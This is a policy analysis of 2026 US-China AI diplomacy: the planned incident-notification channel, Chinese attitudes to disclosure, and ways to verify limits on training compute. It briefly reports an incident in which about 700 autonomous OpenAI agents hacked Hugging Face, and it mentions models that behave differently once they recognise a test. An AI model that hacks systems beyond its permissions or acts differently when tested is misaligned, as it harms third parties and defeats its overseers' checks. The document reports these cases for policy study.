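When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the White House had issued no statement of its own by July.

American officials described the plan in television interviews instead. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. He also said several times that the United States was far ahead.

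Bessent's aim fits badly with a call for openness. Anyone, including a terrorist, can download an open-weight model, so if China took him literally, it would have to stop its companies from releasing their best models. Outsiders would then know less about Chinese AI than they do now.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina, but they took four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the Chinese foreign ministry had made no public comment since confirming the agreement. It isn't clear which government caused the delay.

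### New York and Washington, September 2026

Shortly before the September talks, the US and China signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting (Domino Theory, *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*). Then, on September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In the same week, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

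Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI to "any cross-border activity" and said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, as Sedensky reported.

Bessent didn't say what should become more transparent. He had just described the notification mechanism, so he most likely meant incidents. A Chinese official could also read the phrase as a first step towards asking about chips and unreleased models, but it isn't a request for information about either.

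Beijing's first public account of the talks, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade despite its title. Its one sentence on AI says that the two teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" and does not mention transparency or a notification mechanism.

That was more likely a matter of timing than a refusal to discuss the American proposal in public. Within a week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word. Each also creates a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

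Beijing therefore accepted the only specific proposal Washington is known to have made. Outsiders relying on Xinhua's sentence of September 21 would have misjudged Beijing's position.

At the summit, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's support for safeguards may have been partly tactical, because a general slowdown would help whoever is behind. A government can also favour rules for AI without wanting to disclose what chips it has.

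### Whether the incident channel works

The two governments have agreed to create the channel, but there is no public sign that it has started operating. On November 10 Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but nobody has said publicly what counts as serious.

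In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-source AI. Whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing depends on which incidents the channel covers. It certainly would have if the channel covers any serious loss of control, but perhaps not if it covers only incidents that harm the other country. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face disclosed it, and that the company's chief executive has since wondered what would have happened if it hadn't.

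An alert would also disclose something about capabilities. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of its AI agents and they broke into an American bank. Beijing's alert would confirm that a Chinese model could do this, and Beijing would probably have to say whose model it was. It would have good reason to send the alert if the Americans were about to notice the break-in anyway and might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state, but much less reason to report an accident inside a Chinese laboratory that no foreigner could see. If both governments behaved like this, the channel would prevent some misunderstandings but reveal few secrets, much like China's missile-launch notices.

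Chinese scholars have asked for a clearer arrangement than the one the governments announced. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun suggested that the two sides name the departments responsible and specify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for when one government should contact the other. If Chinese officials feared any commitment to report, scholars at a well-connected university might prefer vaguer terms. Their proposals are only weak evidence of what officials would accept, because neither scholar would have to send the alerts.

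Experience with other hotlines isn't encouraging. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the AI channel is easily within reach but doubts whether the two sides will use it effectively. They add that the channel doesn't involve the private companies that run the models.

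### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. This is the closest Washington has publicly come to proposing an exchange of capability data, but two laboratories can compare how they test a model for hacking ability without disclosing any model's score.

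Trump and Xi met on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) again gives AI one sentence, in which Xi called for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention testing practices or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

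The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing itself confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat Bessent's statement as an American description of a conversation.

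| Talks | Main subject | What China accepted | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risks and misuse | An exchange of views | 2, policy only |
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons and AI | Human control over their use | 2, policy only |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Whether to resume talks | A new dialogue | 2, policy only |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Notification of incidents | A two-way channel | 4 for incidents, once it operates |
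| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Testing practices and human control | Human control in general and, reportedly, "minimum guardrails" | 2, policy only |

China has accepted most of the known US proposals, but very few of them would be hard to accept. Its only clear objection on record concerns export controls.

### What Chinese scholars would disclose

Sun is more pessimistic about capabilities than about incidents. In his May 2026 article, he writes that nuclear weapons and "other key strategic capabilities" remain so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. He also mentions the difficulty of verification and the distrust between the two countries. For military AI, he would build on principles the two sides already share rather than rush into technical cooperation.

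Of these scholars, Sun comes closest to predicting that the nuclear pattern will repeat, but he doesn't actually predict it. He was writing about the military uses of AI, particularly in nuclear command, and doesn't say whether he counts a commercial data centre as a strategic capability. He describes the difficulty as mutual and limits it to the near term. He also sees a lot of room for cooperation on civilian risks, such as loss of control over AI systems, and would like the two countries to develop shared ways of classifying and assessing those risks.

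Sun told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires the two governments to recognise that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other first. If he is right, distrust may be a serious obstacle to exchanging chip totals but a much smaller one to exchanging warnings.

Several Chinese experts favour red lines, agreed limits that neither side will cross. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he proposes that the two countries study those systems step by step and agree on what to rule out. That could eventually require each country to describe how it uses AI in them, a far more sensitive disclosure than the Lima statement. He suggests that scholars and retired officers start defining some of the terms in Track II talks.

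Xiao Qian, also at the Tsinghua centre, calls a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where both sides clearly share a risk. Her proposals include technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who insists on reciprocity, would also have the two countries exchange methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

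None of these proposals includes chip holdings. Cai warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating cloud services and open-source models as security threats. She published this in May, six months before Washington restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies abroad. An American request for a list of rented chips would be the kind of request she was worried about.

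These scholars would therefore disclose how China tests models and when something has gone wrong, but they don't offer to disclose how much computing power China has. They may have left out chips because nobody asked about them, or because they know which subjects their government would rather avoid.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials welcome talks in general terms but say very little about transparency. Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng called for a "race to the top" on safety and said China and the United States should check the brakes before setting off. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo Jiakun said on September 28 that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He also said AI should be governed mainly through the United Nations.

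China's use of the word "reciprocity" doesn't tell us much about how Beijing would answer a request for data. China seems to be asking for equal treatment on AI although it has far fewer chips, whereas it refuses to join nuclear negotiations as an equal because its arsenal is so much smaller. But Xi used almost the same phrase in Shenzhen about drugs, illegal immigrants and online fraud, so it seems to be a standard formula for relations with Washington.

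Official suspicion of AI safety talks is easier to document. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi said AI must stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Beijing has watched Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and AI safety could easily become another justification.

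### How American arguments for talks sound in Beijing

Some Americans defend the talks on grounds that confirm this suspicion. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché who argued that talks let Washington see China's vulnerabilities, also called them a matter of self-preservation. Chow reported her saying that they give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures.

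A US official who wants to talk to China has to explain to other Americans what Washington gains, and intelligence is an easy benefit to cite. There is no evidence that anyone in the Chinese government has responded to Chu's remarks. But the remarks fit the "dilemma of transparency" that some Chinese scholars already believe in, and Chu described the intelligence purpose more bluntly than those scholars do.

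Having Bessent lead the AI talks doesn't ease Beijing's suspicion, because his department helped direct the rule on renting chips, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing has taken part anyway. It agreed to the incident channel less than three weeks after the US agencies accused Chinese companies of theft, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip rule. Chinese officials can also use the talks to study American fears and weaknesses. It is plausible that Beijing sees disclosure as dangerous, and Yuyuan Tantian's warning supports this. But the warning is about Americans using safety to restrict China, and it doesn't mention any danger in revealing numbers. A government could fear such restrictions without seeing disclosure itself as dangerous.

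### What unofficial talks add

If Chinese experts were willing to share technical information with Americans, they might show it first in unofficial meetings. Thorbecke counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions on AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. These discussions provide little evidence because participants rarely publish what others said.

Most of what they publish is about shared dangers. According to Brookings, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, discussed concerns both sides share about AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons. A document from Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, covers the same two subjects and warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled hacking incident for deliberate escalation. These conversations can go into technical detail about what AI might do in general, but not about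 what either country has.

Some Chinese participants are wary of discussing joint testing because they fear spying, according to Geopolitechs. Scholars may also have little to share, since they don't control company data. A professor who told Americans how many chips the army has would be taking an enormous personal risk.

Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore thinks an official dialogue matters even if it achieves little at first. In his view, it gives people in China a "green light" from the top. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes the October discussion where he spoke. Chan would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges, for example on testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test.

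James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he replied, partly because the two sides lack the data that such negotiations need. Getting that data before a treaty may be hard, because China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it gives up sensitive information more readily within a treaty than before one.

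### Who could answer a request

It isn't obvious who in Beijing would reply if Washington asked for evaluation results. Asia Society lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the internet regulator and the army, along with newer technical networks. None has clear authority to judge the most advanced models. The government could ask companies for their results, but only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluations alongside any release in the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by Thorbecke.

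Washington has a similar problem. CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and can't block a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, although its results for Kimi K3 came out the next month. An executive order from the same month asks security agencies to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it needs special attention, and the test is classified. Asia Society explains that publishing the threshold could reveal too much about American cyber operations.

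American officials could therefore describe their testing methods to China in general terms but might not be allowed to say which results would worry them. Chinese officials could fairly do the same. If China sent no test results, the United States couldn't easily tell whether China was withholding them or had never collected them.

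## Terms and methods that could make disclosure acceptable to Beijing

China might refuse one form of disclosure and accept another. Engineers could ease the trade-off between transparency and security by designing checks that let Washington see whether China is keeping an agreement and very little else. Diplomats could also offer China something in return for what it reveals. Such checks would help most if China keeps secrets because it fears what Washington would do with the information, and much less if it does so out of distrust or habit.

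### Proving that no training run was too large

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10^26 operations, about ten times what DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed. China would have to show that its companies were complying, preferably without stating how many chips they have.

Each developer would first keep a record of every large training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals. It would then run the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The developer would hand over the hash, committing itself to the record without showing it to anyone.

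Inspectors then choose parts of the record at random, and a computer repeats the training from one saved copy of the parameters to the next. If the record is true, the results should nearly match. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 percent of a developer's entries were false, inspectors making 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it. This chance is the same however large the developer is, so inspectors don't need to know how much computing it did in total.

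The developer won't want foreigners to see its parameters or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes repeating the samples in a "trusted cluster" that each side secures against the other. The inspectors supply and run the machines, so they know the results are genuine. The developer's side guards the building, controls every cable and checks people as they leave, so it knows only the agreed answer gets out. That answer could be a single yes or no on whether any run exceeded the limit.

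Even yes-or-no answers could reveal roughly how many chips China has if inspectors could choose their own questions. They could ask whether it has more than two million, then whether it has more than three million, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten questions would narrow a range of four million chips to about 4,000. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix the questions in advance.

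A developer could also leave a training run out of the record. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the time, which they might try to estimate from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on Nvidia's A100 chips. A cheating developer can do the recorded work with less electricity than the inspectors have to allow for, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work can use numbers with fewer bits, which the chips process faster. If the inspectors could also repeat the recorded work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent at best.

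That is still a lot of computing in a large cluster. In 100 days, 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 could do at most about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. If the A100 result holds for these chips, the inspectors could miss 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit and five times what V4-Pro needed.

Cankaya and colleagues would instead attach devices to all the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The devices would hash everything that goes in or out, and inspectors could later demand to see the data behind any hash. A glass splitter that divides the light in the cable would give the data centre's owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner could confirm that they received only hashes. A developer could still secretly train a model inside the data centre, but would have trouble getting it out.

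### What is ready

It is much easier to prove how one model was trained, which takes one accurate record, than to prove that nobody trained another, which requires checking every large group of chips.

| Method | What the other side learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of training records | That the developer can't change the record later | Ready, once the parties agree what to record |
| Repeating samples in a trusted cluster | A yes or no | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
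| Devices on network cables | Hashes of the traffic | A design, with no working device yet |
| Power meters | The site's electricity use | Ready, but weak when used alone |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips are poorly suited to a joint training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Security features inside chips | A signed log, or only a yes or no | Needs years of work to resist a government |
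| Visiting inspectors | Whatever they see, including chip types and numbers | Ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever employees tell them | Ready, but of uncertain value |

The methods that are ready now tend to be either weak or revealing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. They called computers that both sides would trust "a tall order". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the security features, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into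 use.

Of the less intrusive methods, slowing the connections between groups of chips is probably the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models for users, but training a large model across many groups would be difficult, and nobody would need to see the code. But Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so this method may not work for long.

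Choosing the chips for a trusted cluster is a particular problem between the United States and China. American inspectors would want to use machines they trust, which might mean sending advanced American chips to China. If they used Huawei chips instead, they would have to worry about hidden functions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests converting the developer's code to run on the inspectors' chips, but the results would match only approximately.

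Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and hundreds of people usually work on a leading model, any of whom could report a violation. But Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law, so an employee would need great courage to report one to foreigners.

### The comparison with warhead inspections

Arms control experts have long worked on the similar problem of how an inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation, processes the secret data internally and displays only a yes or no.

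Some Chinese experts are designing ways to verify warheads even though their government refuses to disclose how many it has. The China Institute of Atomic Energy has developed an AI system to tell real warheads from decoys without giving inspectors sensitive design information, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reports that the system builds on an old US–China proposal.

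The institute objects that existing information barriers work only if both sides trust that they contain no backdoor, according to Hiverlab's *China Launches First AI Nuke Detector for Warhead Verification*, a summary on a technology company's website. China's internet regulator raised the same worry about Nvidia's chips. Some physicists have tried to avoid this problem by using fewer electronics. In a Princeton design that Research & Development World describes, the warhead's owner loads the detectors in advance with the complement of the expected measurement. A real warhead cancels this out, so the inspector never sees its pattern. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another method, by Scott Kemp and colleagues, that protects the measurement with a physical version of a hash, without electronics or software.

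Comparing an object with a known warhead works only if the known warhead is genuine. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear threats, calls this the most fundamental challenge of the approach. AI inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because they can repeat part of a training run, whereas nobody will explode a warhead to prove that it works. Unlike a warhead, however, a chip can switch between uses, answering customers' questions in the morning and taking part in a forbidden training run at night. AI inspectors therefore have to check what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

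An information barrier also hides a warhead's design, but not its location or how many others are with it, which are the facts China guards most. The AI version would protect parameters and data, which many Chinese companies already publish in part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a list of who owns which chips as less sensitive than a record of what the chips do. That is probably true for an American company, but the list is likely to be more sensitive for a Chinese company that gives away its parameters and bought smuggled chips.

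### A sealed inventory

Hashes can also protect a list of chips. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a method designed for North Korea, which feared that a full declaration of its nuclear sites would give the United States a list of targets. North Korea would commit to a complete list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

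Suppose China has 40 large data centres with two million chips in total. It writes a list of 64 entries, 40 for data centres and 24 blank, and adds a long random number to each so that Washington can't guess an entry and test the guess. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. The disclosure could then go as follows.

1. China hands over the final hash, which is 64 characters long. Washington learns nothing about the chips, but China can no longer change the list.
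2. China opens one entry of its choice, perhaps Huawei's well-known site at Horinger. It supplies the entry, the random number and six other hashes, which is enough for Washington to recalculate the final hash and confirm that the entry was on the original list. Inspectors visit and count the chips. Washington learns about one site and nothing about the other 63 entries.
3. The two governments draw eight entries at random. Five turn out to be data centres, with an average of 50,000 chips, and three are blank. Washington can now estimate that about 40 of the 64 entries are data centres and that China has about two million chips. The real number of data centres could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 50, but China has given away a rough total without ever stating one.
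4. Washington names a building that it suspects of being a data centre. If the building is on the list, China can prove it by opening that entry. If it isn't, China can't add it without changing the final hash, and has to let inspectors in or explain why not.

The random draw can catch lies. If four of the 64 entries were false, drawing eight would have a 42 percent chance of catching at least one, and drawing 16 would have a 69 percent chance. China could better hide its total by adding hundreds of blank entries, but then most of the entries drawn would be blank and the check would be nearly useless. The random draw therefore reduces the trade-off between transparency and security compared with an open list, but doesn't eliminate it.

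China could defeat the scheme by leaving out one data centre. If it hid 30,000 chips in a building that looked like a factory, every entry on the list would still be true and match its hash, even if Washington opened all 64. Yet at 40 percent of their top speed, the hidden chips could do about 10^26 operations in 100 days, enough to reach the agreed limit.

Washington would have to find that building by other means. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is easy to recognise. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket. But a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 could go undetected if its owner deliberately hides it. These figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

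Inspectors could also trace every chip from the factory instead of searching for buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. But tracing chips requires asking who made and sold them, which is what China most wants to hide. A sealed list therefore protects China's secrets fairly well only if Washington doesn't ask whether the list is complete.

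A state can also use such methods without an agreement. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a country could announce a limit on its long-range missiles and periodically show that some of its silos are empty. A public random number generator would choose the silos, and satellites would photograph them. This would suit a government that wants to reassure others but sees American requests as traps, because it would not be responding to a request.

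### Pressure or reassurance

McGuire and Wu disagree about what would persuade Beijing to negotiate. McGuire sees three ways to change China's position on AI limits. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up, keep its present policy and wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or apply "maximum pressure". He prefers the last, in which Washington would close every gap in its export controls while holding talks strictly about safety. In his view, once China was 18 to 24 months behind and saw American AI as a grave threat, it would accept limits on itself to get even modest limits on the United States. It would also comply, because it would expect superior American models to detect any cheating.

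Wu, writing about nuclear weapons, thinks pressure would backfire, because threatening to win an arms race or criticising China in public confirms Beijing's belief that arms control is a political weapon. He wants Washington to show restraint in its offensive weapons and missile defences, and to accept that China can retaliate. He also wants Chinese experts to learn, partly through unofficial talks, that reassuring a rival can make both countries safer. The Pentagon stopped funding Track 1.5 nuclear talks in 2019 because official talks weren't making progress, which removed one of the places where this learning happened.

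The nuclear record mostly supports Wu. For decades, China was far behind the United States and faced a much graver threat than export controls, and it built more weapons instead of bargaining for limits. The first Trump administration tried to shame China into negotiations in 2020 and failed. American visitors saw the most of China's nuclear laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s, when relations were better. McGuire's example of the Cuban Missile Crisis shows that a terrifying event can produce agreements, which supports waiting, the option he rejects.

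The best evidence for McGuire's view is that China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 although it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. China also kept talking in autumn 2026 despite new American accusations and chip controls, so pressure doesn't always end talks. But those talks produced no limit on Chinese AI and no exchange of chip data.

Supercomputers are the closest case to AI disclosure. China withdrew from the international ranking and later returned with a machine built from Chinese parts, which suggests that pressure makes it more secretive while Washington can still cut off its suppliers. If maximum pressure worked completely and China had no American chips left to lose, publishing a list of its suppliers would be much less dangerous, so the worst time to ask for that list would be the years before then.

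Wu's approach has weaknesses too. China's arsenal has become much harder to destroy, yet Beijing is no more open about its size, so feeling safer may not be enough to make it disclose more. Nobody has really tested American restraint, and Washington is moving in the other direction with Golden Dome, a planned national missile defence. It is also unclear what restraint would mean for AI. Perhaps Washington could promise not to use declared chip data to enforce export controls, but Beijing would have no way of checking that it kept the promise.

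Reassurance addresses China's fear of attack and its distrust of Washington. Pressure relies on Beijing coming to fear American AI more than it fears disclosure, without addressing any of the reasons for Chinese secrecy.

### Relief from export controls

In exchange for disclosure, Washington could license advanced chips for any Chinese data centre that let inspectors check how it used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that such checks could replace some blanket bans, so that American companies could sell more without helping the Chinese military.

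This option deals most directly with the risk that China would lose chips by disclosing, because disclosure would bring in more of them. The two governments made a similar trade in November 2025, when each suspended some export controls. But Washington could cancel a licence in a day, and China could not then take back what it had revealed. A sealed inventory would help, because China could open a few entries for each batch of licences and stop if the licences stopped.

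Washington would also have to decide what to do about smuggled chips. A Chinese company that declared them would give Washington evidence against its suppliers unless there were some kind of amnesty, but an amnesty would seem to reward smugglers. Beijing might not want the deal either. It has already discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and relying on licensed American chips would give Washington more power over China's AI industry.

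### Equal rules and international inspectors

China accepts inspections of its chemical industry under a treaty that binds every member equally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a similar treaty for AI, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of what V4-Pro needed, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together outside a monitored site.

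Equal rules would address Chinese suspicion of standards that Washington writes for others, but they might not remove the fear of freezing an American lead. The draft would let people keep using existing AI, so American companies could keep their better models, much as the United States kept what it had learned from its nuclear tests. However, the draft acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and lack political support. The agreement would also require nearly complete disclosure of chip holdings, far more than any American official has publicly requested.

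An international body could carry out the inspections, as one does under the chemical weapons treaty. That would make it politically easier for Beijing to admit inspectors, although China would still worry that they might pass information to Washington. Control of the equipment would also matter. Ansari expects many countries to reject any system that lets one government switch off chips remotely. Others have suggested requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

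China is outside the main existing network for this work, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began without it in November 2024 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). China has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. Neither body has the power to inspect anyone, so international inspections of AI would need a new agreement, which could take years.

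### Starting with safety methods

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose a much smaller first step, in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and explain how they test for a short list of dangers, such as hacking, help with weapons, and faulty AI that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would also compare ways to reduce these risks.

The two governments would act "in parallel", Matt Sheehan's term, rather than negotiate, so neither would adopt a safety measure only because the other had. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to the best American models out of the talks. They also oppose using the talks to push China away from open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. Red lines could come later, if the two sides came to trust each other more.

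Regular talks about test methods would mainly address distrust. They might also weaken the habit of secrecy, because officials would have to work out what they are allowed to say. China would risk little, since it could describe its methods without giving scores or mentioning chips. Starting with incident reports would also reveal few secrets.

Chinese officials would still have export controls in mind even if the talks left them off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington shouldn't use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities, but the Treasury Department is involved in both the talks and the chip controls. A Chinese engineer who mentioned where a test had taken place could reveal the use of a rented data centre. Experts could avoid this by separately testing the same open-weight model on their own chips and comparing only the methods and results.

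The proposal also gives China no particular reason to go further. If neither side owes the other anything, China can take part for years without disclosing any figures for its chips or training runs. This makes the talks easy to accept, but they might never produce the numbers that a limit on AI development would require.
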